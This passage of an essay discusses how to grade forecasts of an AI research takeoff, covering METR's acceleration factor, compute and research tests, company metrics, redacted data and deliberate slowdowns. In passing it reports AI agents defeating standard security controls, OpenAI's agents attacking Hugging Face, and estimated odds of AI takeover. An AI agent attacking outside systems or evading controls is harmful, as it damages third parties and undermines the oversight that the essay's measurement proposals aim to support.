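A factor of 3 means that Anthropic's models gain 45 index points a year. If Anthropic has moved to a faster but steady pace, the factor will stay near 1.9. If the yearly gain grows by the same ratio again next year, the factor will rise to about 3.7. A threshold of 2 would not separate these two cases, because the present estimate is too close to it. METR's range already extends to 3, so the test is met only if the central estimate reaches 3.

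The compute test is the most direct check on whether a software loop can sustain itself. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would slow progress unless AI made up for it. Suppose training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If compute growth falls to twofold and software efficiency keeps growing threefold, effective compute grows only sixfold, and progress is about 31 per cent slower. To keep the old pace, software efficiency would have to grow almost sevenfold a year. An acceleration that came mostly from extra chips would fade when compute growth slowed. However, companies may go on buying chips until 2029, in which case nobody could run the test.

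The two research tests are more useful together, because one has a score and the other depends on expert judgement. An agent with a long-run acceptance rate of 30 per cent would have five or more of ten papers accepted about 15 per cent of the time. An agent with a rate of 60 per cent would do so about 83 per cent of the time. Ten papers are therefore enough to tell a weak researcher from a decent one, but too few to tell whether a decent researcher is good.

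Anthropic's Level 5 share has an advantage over the company's more flattering figures because it starts at zero. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude already "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in September. A rise in that figure would be consistent with both views as long as the Level 5 share stayed at zero. The extrapolations that have AI close to running research by late 2027 require the Level 5 share to rise quickly.

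Both camps said in 2025 that they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably do a routine task, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, at the end of 2029. By "reliably" they meant as reliably as a travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient flight but won't book London by accident and then claim to have booked Paris. Given the views they held in 2025, a failure in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence against the AI Futures Project's present forecast, since an AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything should be able to book a flight. Testing reliability would require many tasks, because an agent that fails one time in a hundred still has a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 in a row without a mistake.

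The forecast about incidents is the weakest of the nine. Even if standard controls stopped working against agents, belief in a takeoff should rise only from 50 to 67 per cent. Reviewers should write down what counts as a standard control before the year begins, because almost any control looks obvious after an attack.

The tests overlap. An AI that can replace the technical staff will probably also fill Level 5 and raise the acceleration factor, so three successes at one company should count as little more than one. Stronger evidence would come from success on tests with different weaknesses, such as accepted papers from agents outside the AI companies together with steady progress at a company short of chips.

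### Measures that companies could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Some come from experiments, such as comparing people, AI, and teams of both on the same research tasks. Others come from surveys or ordinary company records.

Their most useful metric for the dispute over takeoff is compute efficiency, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. It roughly measures software efficiency in the growth model, so yearly figures would show whether software efficiency is growing at an increasing rate. Researchers usually calculate it by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, and they may have to train some models just for this purpose.

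The financial metrics are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting compute as a share of all research spending, because the share should rise as AI replaces researchers. But a company that spends $6 billion on compute and $3 billion on staff has a compute share of 67 per cent. If it doubles its compute spending and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 80 per cent without any automation. Headcount is also ambiguous, because a company whose researchers become more productive may hire more of them.

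A list of what AI may do without human approval could be better evidence of who controls research than either. If a company let agents start large training runs alone, it would be trusting them with decisions that people now make. Time-tracking could show whether researchers are moving from writing code to checking it, though Chan and colleagues note that it raises privacy problems. They recommend using the metrics together because none tracks automation closely on its own.

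Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses part of this agenda. The company reports how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check the figures. That would make the Level 5 share much more trustworthy than if Anthropic published it alone.

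### Redacted data and changed benchmarks

Nobody can score a test if the company withholds the result, and Anthropic has already withheld most of METR's best evidence. Before a repeat, Anthropic and METR should therefore agree that METR may publish the acceleration factor, its interval and whether the threshold was met, whatever else Anthropic removes. Saying whether the threshold was met reveals little that could help a competitor.

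Even an agreed verdict could reveal too little. If METR said only that the acceleration factor had passed 3, outsiders would not know how much of the rise came from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive metrics confidentially with auditors or governments, and that governments could publish totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect each company's methods but could hide a takeoff at one of them. If three equally large companies had acceleration factors of 1.5, 1.5 and 6, the industry average would be 3.

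Today's benchmarks will probably be too easy by the end of 2027, so Anthropic will have to add harder ones to its index. Refitting the index can change the scores of old models as well as new ones. If the old pace came out as 18 points a year on the new index instead of 15, a present pace of 45 would give a factor of 2.5 and the test would fail. METR should calculate both paces on the same version of the index, and also report the result on the old version while that version still works.

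The other tests need similar rules. Epoch AI can't reuse a training method once the paper describing it is in the models' training data, so it would have to find new methods of about the same difficulty, preferably before seeing how the models do on them. Anthropic could shift its Level 5 share just by redefining the level, so an outside evaluator should grade a sample of tasks by the September 2026 definitions. If the definitions have to change, the evaluator could grade the same tasks under both versions.

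### Deliberate slowdowns

A forecast can also fail because people acted on it. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

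In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The delay could still distort the measured acceleration. Suppose Anthropic would have gained 29 index points in a year, but the last model needed to reach that total arrives six weeks late. The gain then takes 58 weeks, which is a rate of 26 points a year, and the acceleration factor falls from 1.9 to 1.7 even though the company's researchers work as fast as before. A pause in releases would affect public charts even more, because they would show no new models from Anthropic while its internal models kept improving.

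Christiano wants a much longer pause. He thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he says would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admits few people share this view. A pause of that length would make most forecasts for the end of 2027 impossible to grade.

Slowdowns are also more likely during a takeoff, because companies slow down when their models alarm them. Suppose that in the 200 worlds, companies slow down in 50 of the takeoff worlds and 10 of the ordinary ones, and that the factor never reaches 3 when they do. It then reaches 3 in 30 takeoff worlds and 9 ordinary ones. A reader who sees the factor miss the threshold, but doesn't know whether companies slowed down, should lower their probability of a takeoff only to 43 per cent, rather than to 31.

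### Writing a forecast that assumes no slowdown

Forecasters can deal with this by stating a condition and cancelling the forecast if it fails. Published forecasts usually do only the first half. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and two people could easily disagree about whether Anthropic's six weeks were substantial. A usable version might read:

> By 31 December 2027, METR will publish a central estimate of at least 3 for Anthropic's acceleration factor, measured against March 2024 to October 2025 on the same index. The forecast is void if METR publishes no estimate, or if safety or security measures, voluntary or legal, halt Anthropic's largest training runs for more than 60 days in total during 2027.

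The delay already announced would not void this forecast, but a pause like the one Christiano wants would. Someone other than the forecaster should decide whether the condition has failed before METR publishes its estimate. Otherwise, a forecaster who expects to lose has a reason to claim that a slowdown occurred.

The forecaster should also give a probability for the slowdown itself. If the chance of reaching 3 is 60 per cent without a slowdown and 15 per cent with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30 per cent, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 15, or about 47 per cent. A reader who saw only the overall figure could not tell whether the forecaster doubted a takeoff or expected a slowdown.

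Press reports often mix the two kinds of number. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives Christiano's estimates as 10 per cent within one year and nearly 50 per cent within three. The three-year figure assumes AI companies take no proactive steps, while the one-year figure allows for the chance that they do. The gap between the figures therefore reflects the change in assumptions as well as how fast the risk grows.

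It is also hard to say which delays count as deliberate. OpenAI's research slowed when it restricted its own infrastructure after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Someone who expects a takeoff could call that a pause and void the forecast, while someone who expects ordinary progress could call it the kind of human bottleneck they had predicted. If every safety delay voids a forecast, years of slow progress could pass without any takeoff forecast being graded wrong. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing the overall probability next to the conditional one and having both graded. Then, if unreliable agents keep forcing companies to stop, those delays still count against a takeoff.
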